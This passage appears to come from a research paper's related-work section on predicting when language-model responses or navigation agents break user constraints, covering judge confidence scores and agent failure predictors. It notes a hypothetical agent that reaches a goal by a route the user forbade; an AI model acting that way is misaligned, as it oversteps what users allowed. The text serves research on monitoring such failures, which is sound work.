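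Research on judges could fill more of the gap. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can identify wrong grades given by language models. The same idea applies directly to a constraint that a response either meets or breaks. If a judge decides that a response breaks the constraint, and that verdict has a 90% chance of being right, the response has a 10% chance of complying. Researchers would have to test the judge's confidence against human labels for constraints, since good results on grading might not carry over. This confidence would also reflect only the judge's uncertainty, so it could not show whether the model that wrote the response had any sign of its own failure.

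Work on agents mostly predicts whether a task will succeed. In navigation this can look like instruction following, because the task is an instruction to go somewhere. *GroundControl* (2026) predicts when such agents will fail, and one of the methods it compares measures how much an agent's plan changes from one step to the next. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) sets a threshold for when an agent should ask for help. It calibrates the threshold on the highest score in each run, because the steps of a run depend on each other and runs differ in length. But if success means reaching the destination, these methods would give a low chance of failure to an agent that reliably finds the right room by a route the user told it to avoid.
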